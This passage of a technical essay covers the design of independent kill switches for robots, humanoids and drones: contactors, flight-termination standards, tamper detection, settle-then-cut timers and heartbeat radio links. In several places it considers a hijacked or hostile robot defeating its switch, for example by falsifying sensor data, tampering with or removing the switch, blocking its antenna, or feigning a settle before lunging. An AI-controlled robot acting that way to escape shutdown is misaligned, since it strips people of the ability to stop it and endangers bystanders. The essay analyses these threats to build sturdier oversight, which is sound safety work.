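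The refinery's staff were also slow to recognise the attack. Jeffries and colleagues report that the company's safety system support did not at first see the failures as a security problem and called in specialists only after the failures recurred. If a switch keeps stopping a robot for no apparent reason, the robot's operators could make the same mistake, blaming a bad radio link and disconnecting the switch when somebody has actually been tampering with it.

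Among other measures, Jeffries and colleagues suggest building safety logic from relays, which carries less risk of cyberattack. Relays would be impractical for many of a refinery's safety functions, but they suit a device that only has to open one circuit.

### Flight termination systems

Rocket engineers have needed isolated kill switches for decades. If a rocket heads towards a town, test range staff send a radio command, and a flight termination system on board shuts down the engines or breaks up the vehicle. The rocket's guidance computer may be the cause of the problem, so the termination system can't depend on it.

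The current standard for US ranges requires the termination system to work independently of every other system on the vehicle, and to keep working if any of them fails. It must also have its own main power sources. The Code of Federal Regulations' launch rules, *Flight Termination Systems, Components, Installation, and Monitoring* (2008), have almost the same wording on independence, so the principle has lasted through many changes in rocket technology.

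Independence has always allowed some connections. The Range Commanders Council allows shared connections for three purposes: arming the system or making it safe, sending data to the ground, and shutting down an engine. Any other purpose needs specific approval. A shared component needs approval too, along with a demonstration that it won't make the system less reliable.

The arming connection is the one a robot designer should hesitate to copy. Making the system safe means disabling it, so that it can't destroy the rocket while people are working nearby. Under the standard, any code for this in a guidance computer must meet the same safety requirements as the termination system's own software. Those requirements are adequate for a computer that might fail, but a robot's computer might be under hostile control, so it should have no means of disabling the switch.

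The rules for drones are closer to what a robot needs. A remotely piloted drone with an autopilot must have a way to end the flight that is independent of its normal control link. The normal link must also be able to end the flight as a backup, but the independent path has priority, and the normal link must not be able to override it or make it fail.

The standard also gives range staff, rather than the organisation that built the rocket, control of the termination system. Range staff operate its console during the countdown, and the builder cannot take any action that activates the system without their approval. The builder also cannot change an approved system, even by substituting an equivalent part, without permission from each affected range. The software must have no hidden features, and independent reviewers must check it before the range approves the system. These rules protect the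 system from a builder who would like to save a valuable rocket. A company that earns money from its robots only while they move faces a similar temptation to keep them running.

The required reliability is at least 0.999, demonstrated with 95% confidence. The standard calls for as few components as possible to help achieve this. No single failure may disable the system, so designers usually duplicate the important parts and mount them well apart.

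A rocket's termination system has to work for only one flight, soon after specialists have tested it. A household robot's switch might go unused for years before it is needed, and nobody will check it before each task.

### The Asimov Box

A Princeton University project, described in *Concept and Prototype of an “Asimov Box” for Safeguarding Robots* (Glaser, Bodrova and Silver, 2026), also uses separation, but its aim is to prevent people from using general-purpose robots to cause harm. The design comes from nuclear verification, in which inspectors need to confirm what an object is without learning its secret details. Glaser and colleagues point to a radiation measuring system with two separate sides, for which the host country and the inspectors each provide parts.

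Their box also has two sides. On the black side, the robot's language model turns the user's request into commands for the motors. These go over a one-way link to the red side, which checks them against a set of rules and passes them on, sometimes with changes. The red side never receives the user's request. That could help against attacks that present harmful commands as fiction, because the red side would check the commands without the story.

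In a demonstration with Spot, the user asks the robot to put a metal cube, which may be aluminium or uranium, in a shipping container. If the system is uncertain, it can order a test with a scale or Geiger counter before deciding. It drops any plan that it finds unsafe or can't verify.

This allows a much finer response than cutting the power. The robot can refuse to load uranium and carry on with its other work. But the red side needs data from the robot, and if the measurements come from the robot's own sensors, a hijacked robot could falsify them. The one-way link prevents the language model from reading the red side's reasoning, but not from sending a series of commands that each look harmless. And because the red side can change commands, anyone who took control of it could steer the robot.

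The box is therefore better as a supplement to a kill switch than as a replacement. It could screen commands during normal work, and a separate contactor could cut the power if the screening failed. Taking parts from two parties would also suit the kill switch. A hospital or regulator could supply the switch and the manufacturer could supply the robot, so that neither had to trust the other's electronics.

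### A robot with hands

Separate electronics offer little protection against someone who can open the robot. The G1's chest plate gives access to its computing and power distribution, and its parts plug together with ordinary connectors. The connectors make repairs easier, but the G1 report lists them as places where someone could insert hostile hardware. It adds that several important chips have no tamper-evident packaging.

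No robot is known to have removed its own kill switch, and for now the owner is much more likely to do it. A switch that stops a warehouse robot twice a day because of poor radio coverage costs money, and somebody will eventually look for a way around it. Robots may later become able to remove their own switches. One reply to Deshapriya's post points out that robots will need to repair themselves in the long run, and a robot that can replace its own parts can probably also reach a switch installed among them.

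Placing the switch where the robot's arms can't reach, such as deep in the torso, can make tampering harder, but it doesn't protect the switch from a second robot. A metal enclosure and resin around the circuits would slow any attacker. With fail-safe wiring, cutting the switch's cables stops the robot.

The design also has to withstand attempts to route power around the contactor. One solution is to build the contactor into the battery pack, so that no live conductor is exposed between the cells and the contactor. But batteries wear out, and a cheap replacement pack might not have a contactor. The robot's connector could accept only approved packs, although many owners would object for reasons unrelated to safety.

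Seals reveal tampering afterwards but don't prevent it. A typical seal is a numbered label or wire loop that breaks when someone opens the enclosure. It is useful only if somebody inspects it, compares the number with a record and can recognise a copy. Seals are therefore reasonably effective against an owner who has to show an insurer or regulator that the switch is intact, but they have no effect on a robot that will act within the next minute.

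Tamper detection responds as soon as someone opens the box or drills into it, because doing so breaks a circuit that runs through a small switch under the lid or a mesh of fine wires in the walls. Payment terminals use such circuits to erase their secret keys. In a kill switch, the same circuit could carry the current for the contactor's coil, so breaking it would stop the robot without relying on a processor, even if the kill switch's own battery were flat.

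Legged robots fall over, and a hard fall may break the circuit in an enclosure that nobody has tampered with. Detection that is too sensitive adds to the false stops that tempt owners to remove the switch. Sturdy mounting would help, as would requiring someone to inspect the enclosure before resetting it.

None of this will stop an owner with good tools and plenty of time from removing the switch. A realistic aim is to make removal slow and visible. This is enough for an owner who wants the switch to work, but less satisfactory for neighbours or passers-by who rely on the switch in somebody else's robot.

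### Finding out that an isolated switch is dead

Isolation makes it harder to notice a failure. In many machines, the controller checks the contactor through a spare set of contacts and won't let the machine start if the main contacts have welded together. An isolated switch doesn't get this check, so if its contacts weld, the robot will still run normally and the fault will only show when someone tries to stop it.

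The switch can report its own condition without involving the robot. The module in the patent by Morin and colleagues has lights for the radio link, the radio's power and the battery. A switch could also send its status to the operator by radio. But a working radio and battery don't prove that the contactor will open. A lamp wired to the motor side of the contactor would show whether power was still getting through after a stop, and it wouldn't compromise isolation as long as it had no connection to the switch's logic.

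The surest check is to press the button and see whether the robot stops. If a switch fails dangerously at a constant rate λ, and someone tests it at intervals of T hours and repairs any fault, the average probability that it is dead when needed is about λT/2. The simple contactor circuit in the handbook by Hauke and colleagues has a λ of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which gives these results:

| Interval between tests | Average chance that the switch is dead |
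|---|---|
| One day | 1 in 76,000 |
| One week | 1 in 11,000 |
| One year | 1 in 210 |
| Ten years | 1 in 21 |

This circuit would need a test about every ten weeks to reach the 0.999 that the Range Commanders Council requires, even without the Council's margin for statistical confidence. A remote switch has more parts and would probably need testing more often. The calculation covers only random faults, not sabotage, which could happen the day after a test.

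Operators could test the remote switch often, with little extra work, by using it to turn the robot off at the end of each working day, after the robot has sat down. This would test the button, the radio link and the contactor together. It would not show whether the contactor can interrupt the much larger current of a running robot, so an occasional test under load would still be necessary.

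## Should the switch do nothing except cut the power?

Besides cutting the power, an isolated switch could order the robot to brake, sit down or back away from a person. Marshall and Everson wanted to add a command that would let a drone land. Each of these commands would make some stops gentler, but it would also give whoever controls the switch a way to move the robot.

### The case for a single action

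A switch that only cuts the power is easy to inspect because its contact is either open or closed, and a technician can tell which with a voltmeter. To check a switch with five commands, the technician would have to try each command while the robot walks, climbs stairs and lifts a box, and repeat the tests whenever the manufacturer changed the robot's software.

A switch that can only cut the power also avoids confusion between commands. If a receiver accepts several, an error could turn "sit" into "stand". With a single action, the designer can handle every doubtful situation, such as a garbled message, a weak battery or a failed self-test, by having the switch open the contact.

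The most important advantage of cutting the power is that it doesn't depend on the robot's software, because a motor without current produces no torque. A command to sit, by contrast, works only if one program receives it and another keeps the robot balanced on the way down.

Some devices are more flexible. The emergency unit for a wheeled robot described in Husarion's *EMU Configuration* can stop the robot's movement, cut the power to the user's own equipment or turn off the whole robot, depending on the settings of small switches on its circuit board. Husarion sensibly tells users to test the settings before they need them. The drawback of this flexibility is that a wrong setting looks normal until an emergency.

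The argument for a switch that only cuts the power depends on the robot being safe without power. That is true of a warehouse cart on a level floor but not of a walking humanoid, so an attacker who can only cut a humanoid's power can still make it fall on someone.

### Where to make the cut

| Where the switch acts | What stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | Motors, computers, sensors and radios | Only the switch, and any equipment with its own battery |
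| Motor supply | Motors and the electronics that drive them | Computers, sensors, cameras and radios |
| Motor drive ("safe torque off") | The motors' torque | Everything else, with the motor supply still live |

Cutting the power at the battery is the most thorough choice. It also turns off any AI running on the robot, so the AI can no longer call another robot for help. But the robot stops recording what happened and can't report where it is, which makes the cause of the incident harder to find.

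Cutting power only to the motors keeps the cameras and records available. It requires separate wiring for the motors and the computers, which the G1's single main board doesn't offer. The designer also has to check where the brakes get their power. In many robots, a spring applies the brakes and an electric current holds them off. If that current comes from the computers' supply, the brakes will stay off after the motors lose power.

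Safe torque off blocks the signals that make the drive's transistors switch. A brushless motor needs those transistors to switch current between its windings in the right order to keep turning. According to the Siemens manual *Safety Functions integrated in the drive*, the torque drops to zero at once, but a moving motor coasts to a standstill unless an external brake stops it. Safe torque off has no contact to wear out. A single transistor stuck on can't keep the motor turning, because steady rotation needs several to switch in sequence.

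For a fixed machine with one or two large drives, safe torque off is often the best choice. A humanoid such as the G1 has 29 driven joints, so safe torque off would need a path from the switch to each of 29 drives, all inside electronics that the robot's manufacturer designed and can change. A contactor at the battery needs only one path, and the safety argument doesn't have to cover the drives.

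### Arcs and welded contacts

Opening a battery circuit is harder than opening a mains circuit of the same voltage. When contacts separate under load, current briefly continues to flow through a channel of hot gas called an arc. Mains current is alternating and falls to zero 100 or 120 times a second, and the arc can go out each time. A battery's direct current doesn't fall to zero in this way, so the arc burns until the gap is wide enough or something stretches and cools it. Many small relays that can switch 250 volts of alternating current can therefore switch only about 30 volts of direct current at the same load, which is too little for a 48-volt robot.

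Contactors for direct current often use magnets to push the arc that forms between the opening contacts sideways until it breaks. Some of these magnets work well only if the current flows in one direction. Robot motors return current to the battery when they brake, so the current may be flowing backwards when the operator presses the button. A robot therefore needs a contactor that can interrupt the full current in either direction.

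The contacts often weld together as they close. Motor drives have capacitors that steady their supply, and an empty capacitor draws a very large current for an instant. If a 48-volt battery is connected through wiring with a resistance of 20 milliohms, the current could briefly reach 2,400 amperes. That is enough to melt spots on the contacts, which fuse as they cool.

The usual remedy is to charge the capacitors through a resistor first. With a 10-ohm resistor and 10 millifarads of capacitance, the current never exceeds 4.8 amperes, and the main contact can safely close after about half a second. But current can bypass the main contact through the resistor, so the resistor needs its own contact that opens during a stop.

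A second contactor in series can still cut the power if the first welds shut. The spare contacts that reveal a weld can connect to the switch's own circuit instead of the robot's controller, so even an isolated switch can prevent the robot from restarting after a weld.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* cites figures for such a pair from a Siemens reference design. The two monitored contactors contribute 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour to a total of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ for the whole emergency stop, including the button and controller. That is about 150 times lower than the rate for the single-contactor circuit in Hauke and colleagues, although the two calculations use different parts and assumptions.

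A pair is less useful when a single cause, such as a current surge, affects both contactors. A second calculation for the Siemens pair, which assumes that a tenth of failures have a common cause, gives a failure rate five times as high. Always opening one contactor slightly before the other can reduce the shared wear, because the first takes all the arcing and the second stays in good condition in case the first welds.

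### Extra supplies and the coil's appetite

A contactor stops only the current that passes through it. A gripper, sensor mast or other accessory may have its own battery, as the Army drone's motor controllers did when its rotors kept spinning after a kill. Chargers also supply power. Agility Robotics says Digit can dock to a charger without human help, and if a charger connects on the motor side of the contactor, a docked robot may still be able to move after a stop. The designer should list every energy source on the robot and measure the voltage at the motors after a stop, with all accessories attached.

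The contactor's coil also needs a constant supply of power. *OUXT Polaris* (Okamoto, Nagata and colleagues, 2023) describes an autonomous boat that the team entered in a robotics competition. The boat has stop switches on the outside of the hull, one of them wireless, and any of them turns off the propulsion. The coil of an ordinary relay would have used about 10 watts, which the team considered too much for their battery, so they chose a relay that takes voltage only at the moment it turns on and uses little power afterwards.

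Whether this relay is fail-safe depends on how it stays closed, which Okamoto and colleagues don't explain. Some low-power relays need a strong current to close and a much weaker one to stay closed, so they open if the control supply fails. Others lock in position, mechanically or with a permanent magnet, and need a second pulse to open. If the boat has one of these and its control battery runs flat, the propulsion stays on and the stop switches may do nothing. The engineers report a large saving in power and call the circuit reliable, but they don't report disconnecting the control supply while the relay was closed, a quick test that would show whether it opens.

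They also added a latch, which keeps the stop in force even if the pressed switch's contacts separate. An electronic latch can lose its stored state when its power fails, so it has to restart in the stopped state.

The saving matters less on a robot that uses a lot of power anyway. *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (Lenz, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) describes a wheeled robot of about 140 kg whose 48-volt, 30-ampere-hour battery lasts about two hours, so it draws 720 watts on average. A 10-watt coil would shorten the two hours by less than two minutes, a small loss in exchange for a contact that opens by itself.

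### The energy that remains

Opening the contactor disconnects the battery, but the robot still has energy in its circuits, its motion and its height. A capacitor stores half its capacitance times the square of its voltage, so 10 millifarads at 48 volts hold ½ × 0.01 × 48² ≈ 11.5 joules. A falling body releases its mass times gravity times the height it drops, so a 70 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops 0.7 m releases 70 × 9.81 × 0.7 ≈ 480 joules.

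| Store of energy | Amount | What happens to it after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Battery, 48 V and 30 Ah | 5,200,000 J | It stays behind the open contact |
| Capacitors, 10 mF at 48 V | 11.5 J | The motors and electronics use it up |
| 70 kg humanoid walking at 1 m/s | 35 J | It carries the robot forward |
| 16 kg box held 1 m above the floor | 157 J | The box may fall |
| The same humanoid's height | 480 J | The robot falls |

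The capacitors are a minor concern, since at 720 watts they would be empty in 16 milliseconds. The contactor removes nearly all the energy on board, but the small remainder is dangerous in a humanoid because it includes the energy of the fall. The fall releases about 42 times as much energy as the capacitors hold, and more than twice the 225 joules that Sabouri calculated for a running robot dog and considered enough to injure someone severely.

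The fall can also damage the electronics. The battery could no longer absorb the current, so if the drives were still braking the joints and returned even a tenth of the 480 joules to the capacitors, the voltage would rise to about 109 volts. A resistor that connects automatically when the voltage gets too high prevents this without involving the robot's software.

### Brakes and held loads

For wheeled robots, spring-applied brakes solve most of the problem. MiR's *Safety functions overview* describes a wheeled transport robot whose emergency stop cuts the power and applies such brakes. The same contact can do both, so the switch still has only one action.

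Robot arms use similar brakes, but mainly to hold a position. Doosan warns that its brakes are not meant to slow a moving arm and that an immediate power cut can wear them. It recommends a powered stop unless the immediate cut is necessary. The wear is acceptable if somebody uses the kill switch on a moving arm once in several years, but the switch would be a poor way to end every shift unless the arm has already stopped.

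When the arm holds a load, the order in which the brake and motor lose power matters. Lenze's *i700 BS* describes a stop sequence in which the brake loses its current 100 milliseconds before the motor loses its torque, so that a suspended load doesn't sag while the brake closes. A single contact cuts both at once, so the load can fall until the brake grips. If that took the full 100 milliseconds, a freely falling load would drop about 5 cm, though friction in the gears would usually reduce this. A drop of 5 cm could crush fingers under a heavy casting, though it would hardly matter for a box of towels.

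Mechanical design can make cutting the power safer without adding commands to the switch. A counterweight can balance the arm, some gears don't turn backwards under a load, and a spring-closed gripper keeps its hold when the power fails. But a locked arm can trap somebody, so rescuers need a way to release the brakes by hand.

Brakes help a humanoid much less. They would add weight at every joint, and a robot that locks all its joints in the middle of a step falls over. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes more generally that freezing a legged robot mid-stride may cause a fall.

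### Humanoids and the balanced standstill

Aaron Prather, who chaired an expert group on humanoids at the engineering association IEEE, said in t3n's *Warum humanoide Roboter ihre eigenen Sicherheitsregeln brauchen* that the red button doesn't really work for a humanoid. The robot would probably fall over, which can be more dangerous than letting it carry on.

Machine safety standards assume that a machine becomes safe when it loses power and stays safe without doing anything, but a humanoid stays upright only while its motors and balance software are working. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, an August 2026 paper by Siemens engineers, calls this mismatch the fail-passive gap. The engineers therefore chose a balanced standstill, with the power on, as their robot's safe state.

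A test of the idea used a Unitree G1 that carried small cubes between two stations in a work cell of 3 by 1.5 m. A light curtain guarded the open side. If someone crossed it or pressed the emergency stop, a safety-rated controller outside the robot sent a wireless stop message. A program on the robot's computer received the message and told the walking software to bring the robot to a halt, with no contactors in the cell to cut the power.

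The engineers interrupted the connection in four ways, three times each, to test what happens when it fails. The G1 came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials and never fell. This is encouraging, but 12 successes are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 22%, at 95% confidence. The engineers left the stopping distances at different speeds and the rate of false stops to a later study.

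The estimated worst-case response time to a stop command is about 1.1 seconds. This is the sum of the longest times for each step, with 39 milliseconds for the wireless message, the longest delay measured. If the message takes the 192 milliseconds that the system allows, the total is 1.27 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s, the speed assumed in the standard for placing light curtains, would cover about 2 m in that time, which is more than the length of the cell's shorter side.

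The stopping time also depends on the robot's stride. The G1 can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but with one foot in the air it usually has to complete the step first. Stopping too abruptly can make it fall. Cutting the power to a motor doesn't depend on completing a step or keeping balance, which is why the reference design with two contactors could earn the highest safety ratings. The engineers claim no such rating for the humanoid because nobody knows how often its balance software fails dangerously.

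The balanced standstill is a sensible protective stop, but it would not work as a kill switch, because the message goes to a computer that may have crashed or come under an intruder's control. Even if the computer is working and no intruder controls it, the robot would have to sit or kneel before somebody could safely turn it off.

### How often can a humanoid stop without falling?

Two groups have tried to predict whether a humanoid can stop safely from a given position. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, simulated a G1 picking up an object, carrying it and putting it down. At many points, they handed control to a program that makes the robot stand still with its arms in a set position. When they chose these points at regular intervals, the stop ended in a fall or collision about 28% of the time. In most failures, the legs stayed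 in place and the upper body hit something, because the stopping program had no information about the surroundings.

They then trained a neural network to recognise the moments when a stop would fail. On the real robot, it identified 94% of the unsafe moments but raised a false alarm at 30% of the safe ones. In simulation, a stricter setting caught more than 99% of the unsafe moments, and Sun and colleagues argue that this meets the requirements of SIL 2. That seems premature, because the result came from a simulation and another version of the network went from catching 89% of the unsafe moments to 75% when there was more friction between the feet and the floor. Three of the researchers later co-wrote *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, which concludes that a monitor trained on data cannot by itself supply the evidence needed for certification.

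In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained the program that stops the robot. It brought a simulated G1 to a standstill in 96.4% of about 180,000 attempts from positions not used in training. It succeeded more than 94% of the time at speeds below 2 m/s, and the limit of what it could recover from was around 2 to 3 m/s.

Two further networks estimate whether an upright stop is still possible. The robot attempts one only if both estimates have been favourable for the last five control steps (a tenth of a second). Otherwise it switches to damping, in which the motors only resist movement as the robot goes down. The combined rule wrongly approved 31 of the 797 stops that ended in failure.

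On a real G1, Long and colleagues triggered stops near the riskiest moment of each movement. The robot failed in 1 to 3 of 30 trials for each of the three easiest movements, and in 28 of 30 for the hardest. Even working software designed to prevent falls therefore can't prevent all of them. Whichever kind of stop a humanoid has, people near it need enough distance or a barrier to protect them if it falls.

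Damping could also work without software. A motor resists turning when its windings are connected to each other, even without a battery. A relay at each joint could make this connection whenever the power goes off. The robot would still fall, though probably more slowly. A G1 would need 29 relays, one for each joint.

### The draft standard and the makers

ISO is writing a standard for these robots, ISO 25785-1, which it lists as a committee draft open for comment. The draft covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, including two-legged, four-legged and wheeled ones. It excludes drones, robots that a person steers the whole time, and robots in homes and other non-industrial settings.

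In February 2026, Carole Franklin of the US automation association A3 said in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* that the standard was planned for publication in about May 2028, and that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part. A European version is also in preparation, according to *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, a project page of Germany's standards body, DIN.

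The most important question for a kill switch is whether the robot must end up without power. Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics, who leads the ISO working group, told t3n that the standard should set the goal and let designers choose the method. The Information reports that roboticists are divided over how strict the standard should be.

*Physical AI* explains that the existing standard for electrical equipment generally requires emergency stops to end with the power off, but allows exceptions when keeping it on prevents additional hazards and the robot's standstill is monitored. If the new standard takes the same approach, a humanoid could comply without a kill switch, and buyers who want one would have to ask for it.

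Agility Robotics has moved from a remote emergency stop alone to several layers of protection. Its humanoid Digit now has a category 1 stop and an onboard safety controller separate from the main control system. The safety controller is rated PL d, the second-highest level, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. Agility Robotics says the robot also makes a controlled stop if it loses communication. The company still keeps its deployed robots behind barriers but hopes the next generation won't need them.

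Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, told t3n that a robot needs time to reach a safe state. It might put down its load and get onto its hands and knees before switching off. This would solve the remaining problem with the balanced standstill, because a robot on its hands and knees doesn't have far to fall.

According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the power stays on until the robot can stop without falling. If the cut has to wait for the robot's software to report a safe posture, faulty or hostile software could keep the power on forever by never sending the report. A timer that cuts the power without depending on the software removes this problem.

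### Settle, then cut

Industrial motor drives offer the same kind of timed stop as the delay-relay circuit in Hauke and colleagues. The stop described in SEW-Eurodrive's *SS1-t* ends in safe torque off and doesn't monitor whether the motor is slowing down. A second manual page, SEW-Eurodrive's *SS1-t (safe stop 1 with time control according to EN 61800-5-2)*, notes that a safety relay with a delayed contact can provide the final cut. This suits an isolated switch because the relay needs no information from the motor.

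Boston Dynamics uses the same sequence on Spot. The company's *Robot Services* warns that cutting the motor power abruptly makes the robot drop, and recommends letting it settle first. Spot then tries to stop and sit down before the power goes off, according to *E-Stop Service*. It begins the same sequence if a controlling device goes too long without contacting it. A second time limit cuts the motor power regardless of the robot's state. The robot is usually allowed 3 to 4 seconds to settle, according to the interface file (Boston Dynamics, 2022).

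Spot's version depends largely on software. It protects against a walking program that stops responding or fails to keep the robot balanced, but an intruder who controls the computer running the service might be able to change what it does. The settings can also weaken it. Boston Dynamics allows a time limit of up to 65,530 seconds for the main controlling device, so Spot could run for 18 hours without a signal from that device. Since version 3.3 of the software, Spot can also operate without the service.

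An isolated kill switch could use the same idea in four steps:

1. The operator presses the button, or the heartbeat stops.
2. The switch starts its own timer and sends the robot a signal to settle, over a line that carries nothing back.
3. The robot puts down its load and sits or kneels, if its software is working and willing.
4. When the time runs out, the contactor opens, whatever the robot is doing.

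The timer must be at least as trustworthy as the contactor. The delay should be fixed in the circuit, a second press must not restart it, and a fault in the timer should open the contactor early. The settle signal is allowed to fail, because the power would still be cut on time and the robot would fall as it would have with an immediate cut.

This arrangement makes an exception to the rule that the switch should only cut the power, because the switch now also sends the robot a signal. But the robot can ignore the signal, and someone who gained control of the switch could use the signal only to make the robot settle before turning it off. The extra circuit is small and greatly benefits a robot that balances. Most stops will probably come from radio gaps, cautious operators and ordinary faults. In many of these cases the software can still make the robot kneel, so an immediate cut would needlessly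 damage the robot and endanger bystanders.

### What the delay concedes

If the controller is hostile, the delay gives it several seconds of full power and advance warning of the cut. At 3 m/s, the highest forward speed that Long and colleagues commanded when training their stopping program, a humanoid could cover 12 m in 4 seconds. It could also use its arms throughout, attack the switch, or move to the top of a staircase so that the loss of power does the most harm. A 1-second delay would reduce the distance to 3 m but leave the robot little time to kneel.

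The switch has to warn the robot before cutting the power, because the robot can't settle unless it knows that it should. A designer could put a motion sensor inside the switch and cut the power early if the robot doesn't slow down within the first second. But a hostile robot might still pretend to settle and then lunge, and an honest robot that stumbles might lose power just as it is recovering. Any proof would also have to cover the sensor's program.

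A separate control for an immediate cut is simpler. The ordinary button would let the robot settle, and a second button under a cover would open the contactor at once. The operator would have to judge which to press. ISO's rules for emergency stops are meant to avoid such judgements, and a person in another building may not see enough to judge well. Still, an operator who has seen the robot fail to respond to the first button has a good reason to press the second.

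The right delay also depends on the robot. A wheeled robot with spring-applied brakes on level ground needs none. A four-legged robot can sit down within a few seconds and doesn't have as far to fall as a humanoid. For a humanoid that works behind barriers, 4 seconds is a reasonable allowance if the barriers can hold it. If a humanoid works among people and somebody may have taken it over, neither option is good, because cutting the power immediately may drop 70 kg on a bystander and waiting leaves the robot free to attack.

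### Drones in flight

A drone in the air cannot reach a safe position within a few seconds. A 2 kg drone falling from 50 m would release about 980 joules, twice as much as the humanoid. A controlled descent from that height at 2 m/s would take 25 seconds. In that time, a hostile controller could fly the drone 250 m at 10 m/s, so a delay long enough for a landing largely defeats the purpose of the switch.

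A parachute is a better match for a switch that only cuts the power. An electromagnet can hold a spring-loaded parachute closed and release it when the power is lost, without any command. However, the rotors would have to stop before the parachute's lines could reach them, and a parachute needs height to open and drifts with the wind. An immediate cut without a parachute is the simplest choice over a closed test range. A drone flying over a crowd may land on someone even with a parachute, so the operator has to rely mainly on keeping it away from people.

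## How does the stop command get through, and who may send it?

The operator's stop command has to reach the contactor to open it, usually by radio when the robot is in another building. The switch has to handle lost commands, because metal and concrete weaken radio signals, and false commands, because anyone nearby can transmit on the same frequencies.

### Stop commands and heartbeats

Some robots, such as the Army's drones, run until their switch receives a stop command. Others, such as Athena, run only while their switch keeps receiving a heartbeat signal. IEC 62745, a 2017 international standard for wireless machine controls, calls a stop that follows a transmitted command an active stop, and one that follows the loss of a valid signal a passive stop.

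The table compares how the two schemes respond to radio problems. Jamming means transmitting noise that drowns out the real signal, and a dead zone is a place the signal doesn't reach.

| Event | Robot that runs until it receives a stop command | Robot that runs only while it receives a heartbeat |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody jams the channel | The operator can't stop it | It stops |
| Something shields the antenna | The operator can't stop it | It stops |
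| It enters a dead zone | The operator can't stop it until it comes out | It stops there, and somebody may have to fetch it |
| The transmitter's battery runs flat | The operator can't stop it | It stops |
| Somebody sends convincing false messages | It stops when it shouldn't | It may keep running after the operator has pressed the button |

If a robot stops only when it receives a stop command, a hijacker can keep it running by jamming the signal. Jamming requires no knowledge of the messages, and cryptography can't prevent it. If the robot instead runs only while it receives a regular heartbeat signal, jamming stops it. To keep it running, the hijacker has to produce valid heartbeats, which cryptography can make practically impossible. The heartbeat also keeps a hijacked robot from going far beyond the transmitter's range.

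The robot itself might interfere with the stop signal. Its Wi-Fi transmitter could drown out the switch's receiver, or an arm could cover the antenna. Neither would help a robot stay on if the switch needs a heartbeat, a regular signal, and cuts the power when that signal stops arriving.

Anyone with a jammer can stop a robot that halts when it loses its signal. That is a nuisance with a warehouse cart, but a humanoid can fall over and a drone can crash. Radios that change frequency many times a second are harder to jam, though a strong enough transmitter nearby will still jam them.

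The two schemes also work well together. When the operator presses the button, the transmitter can send a stop command and then fall silent. IEC 62745 notes that the command gives a quicker stop, because the receiver doesn't have to wait to detect the silence. If the command is lost, the silence still stops the robot.

### How many missed heartbeats should stop the robot?

Every radio link loses some messages, so a switch that cut the power after one missing heartbeat would stop the robot constantly. Designers usually require several misses in a row. Suppose that each heartbeat has a probability *p* of not arriving, independently of the others, and that the switch acts after *k* consecutive misses. The average number of heartbeats until a false stop is then

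(1/*p*ᵏ − 1) / (1 − *p*).

If 1% of heartbeats are lost and the limit is three misses, this gives 999,999 / 0.99, or about 1.01 million heartbeats. At ten heartbeats a second, they take 28 hours. The table gives the results for other limits.

| Misses in a row | Silence before the stop | Average time between false stops, one robot | The same for a fleet of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 s | 17 minutes | 10 seconds |
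| 3 | 0.3 s | 28 hours | 17 minutes |
| 4 | 0.4 s | 117 days | 28 hours |
| 5 | 0.5 s | 32 years | 117 days |

Allowing one more miss before the robot stops makes false stops 100 times rarer and adds only 0.1 seconds to the delay, during which a robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 15 cm. On these figures, five misses is the best choice. It also fits the standard, which recommends at most 0.5 seconds of silence before an automatic stop.

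If a humanoid is allowed to settle before the power is cut, this silence adds to the settling time. A hostile humanoid that can run at 3 m/s would have 4.5 seconds instead of 4 and could cover another 1.5 m.

### Losses that come together

The figure of 32 years between false stops assumes that heartbeats are lost independently, which is seldom true on a real radio link. When a robot walks behind a steel shelf, it loses every heartbeat until it comes out the other side. If it spends one second in every 100 behind a shelf and has perfect reception otherwise, it still loses 1% of its heartbeats. But it makes a false stop every 100 seconds, whether the limit is three misses or five.

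If missed heartbeats cluster even mildly, false stops happen much more often than estimated. Suppose that 1% of heartbeats still go missing overall, but that after one miss the next heartbeat has a 50% chance of going missing too. A run of misses then begins once in 200 heartbeats, and one run in 16 reaches five misses, so there is a false stop every 3,200 heartbeats, or about every five minutes. To restore the rate of one false stop in 28 hours, the designer would have to allow 14 misses, or 1.4 seconds of silence, which is nearly three times the recommended limit.

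Sending heartbeats more often hardly helps, because a shelf that blocks ten messages a second will also block twenty. An extra radio link helps if it fails for different reasons, which is why Athena uses three links. But a steel lift car, or a jammer that covers all their frequencies, may block all three.

An installer should therefore record the length of every gap in the signal, rather than the average loss rate, while driving the robot over its whole working area with people and vehicles moving around it. Adjusting an antenna closed the gaps in the Army's field test. In a building, an extra transmitter near the lift may help more than a longer time limit.

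Some dead zones will remain. A robot that stops in one can't restart until the signal returns, so somebody has to bring a transmitter close to it. Under IEC 62745, restored communication alone must not start any hazardous movement. The operator also has to take a deliberate action, such as releasing a control and pressing it again, so that the robot doesn't set off while somebody is leaning over it to find out why it stopped.

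### The robots that kept their last command

A heartbeat works only if the part that controls the motors stops them when the heartbeat stops. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Bremers and colleagues, 2024) describes two robotic rubbish bins deployed in plazas in Manhattan and Brooklyn. Hidden researchers steered them over Wi-Fi. The motors were idle by default. A researcher had to hold down a button to drive a robot, and letting go stopped it.

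In early tests, however, the motor controller kept executing the last message it had received. If a robot went out of range just before the stop message arrived, it kept moving, and the researchers' software could not stop it without a connection. Letting go of the button stopped the robot only if one more message got through, so the stop was not fail-safe.

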